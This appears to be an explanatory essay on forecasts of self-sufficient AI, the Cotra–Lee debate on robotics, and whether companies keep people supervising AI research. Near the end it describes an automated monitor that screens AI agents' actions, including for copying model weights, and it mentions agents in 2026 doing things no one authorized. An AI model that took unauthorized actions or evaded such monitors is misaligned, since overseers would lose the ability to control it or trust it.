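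She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Counting from 2026, that means roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. She expects the last step to be short because, at parity, AI companies would have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She warns that adequacy will be hard to detect, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

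### Factories, mines and hands

Cotra applies the same milestones to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. AI that managed all of this alone could keep expanding even if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, debated when self-sufficient AI might arrive. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

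Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee thinks robots lack the dexterity and durability of a human body, and that going from a good prototype to a hundred million affordable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. He bases this partly on delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years ago and still aren't everywhere. He also doubts that AI would know enough, because much of what chip industry workers know isn't in any textbook. If they all disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that AI will get better at learning by trial and error. She suspects that today's robots are limited more by the AI controlling them than by their hardware.

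Lee's long forecast therefore doesn't mean that AI research will need people for fifty years. He also accepts that AI could in theory run a society a decade or more before it becomes self-sufficient, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. Cotra thinks thousands of such people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. Either way, this society would collapse without its people, but its economy would be very different from today's.

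### If companies keep people in the loop anyway

AI companies may decide to keep supervising AI that could work without them. In 2026 companies paused training or withheld a model after agents did things no one had authorized. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it shouldn't necessarily try to get there quickly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help them pace AI progress. If such restraint lasts, forecasts based on capability alone will date autonomous AI labor too early.

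Competition makes it harder for a company to keep supervising its AI. Suppose a company that does so makes 1.5 years' worth of progress a year, while a rival that drops supervision makes two. The first company would lose a lead of six months' worth of progress in a year. Rules that applied to every company would prevent this, but Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

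A company may also keep its research going when it restricts one model. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and within a week the computing power it allocated to one kind of training for them fell by 59 percent. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to work on other models, so the restriction slowed work on the most dangerous model far more than it slowed this kind of training overall.

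What people supervise also matters. Anthropic describes a future in which AI keeps making research more efficient while people still choose its direction, and it thinks it is on that path, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would have less than five minutes to supervise what used to be a full day's work in the first case, and about 29 seconds in the second. Even the Bun port took about ten minutes of supervision for each day of work it replaced. People in such a company could set goals and approve major decisions, but they couldn't check the work itself.

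Anthropic has already moved some way toward this. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before it happened. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. People review each blocked action within a week. This resembles Waymo's arrangement, in which people handle only the exceptions, and it could last for years without slowing research much. But the monitor checks for harmful behavior, such as an agent copying a model's weights, and wouldn't stop an agent from running a badly designed experiment.
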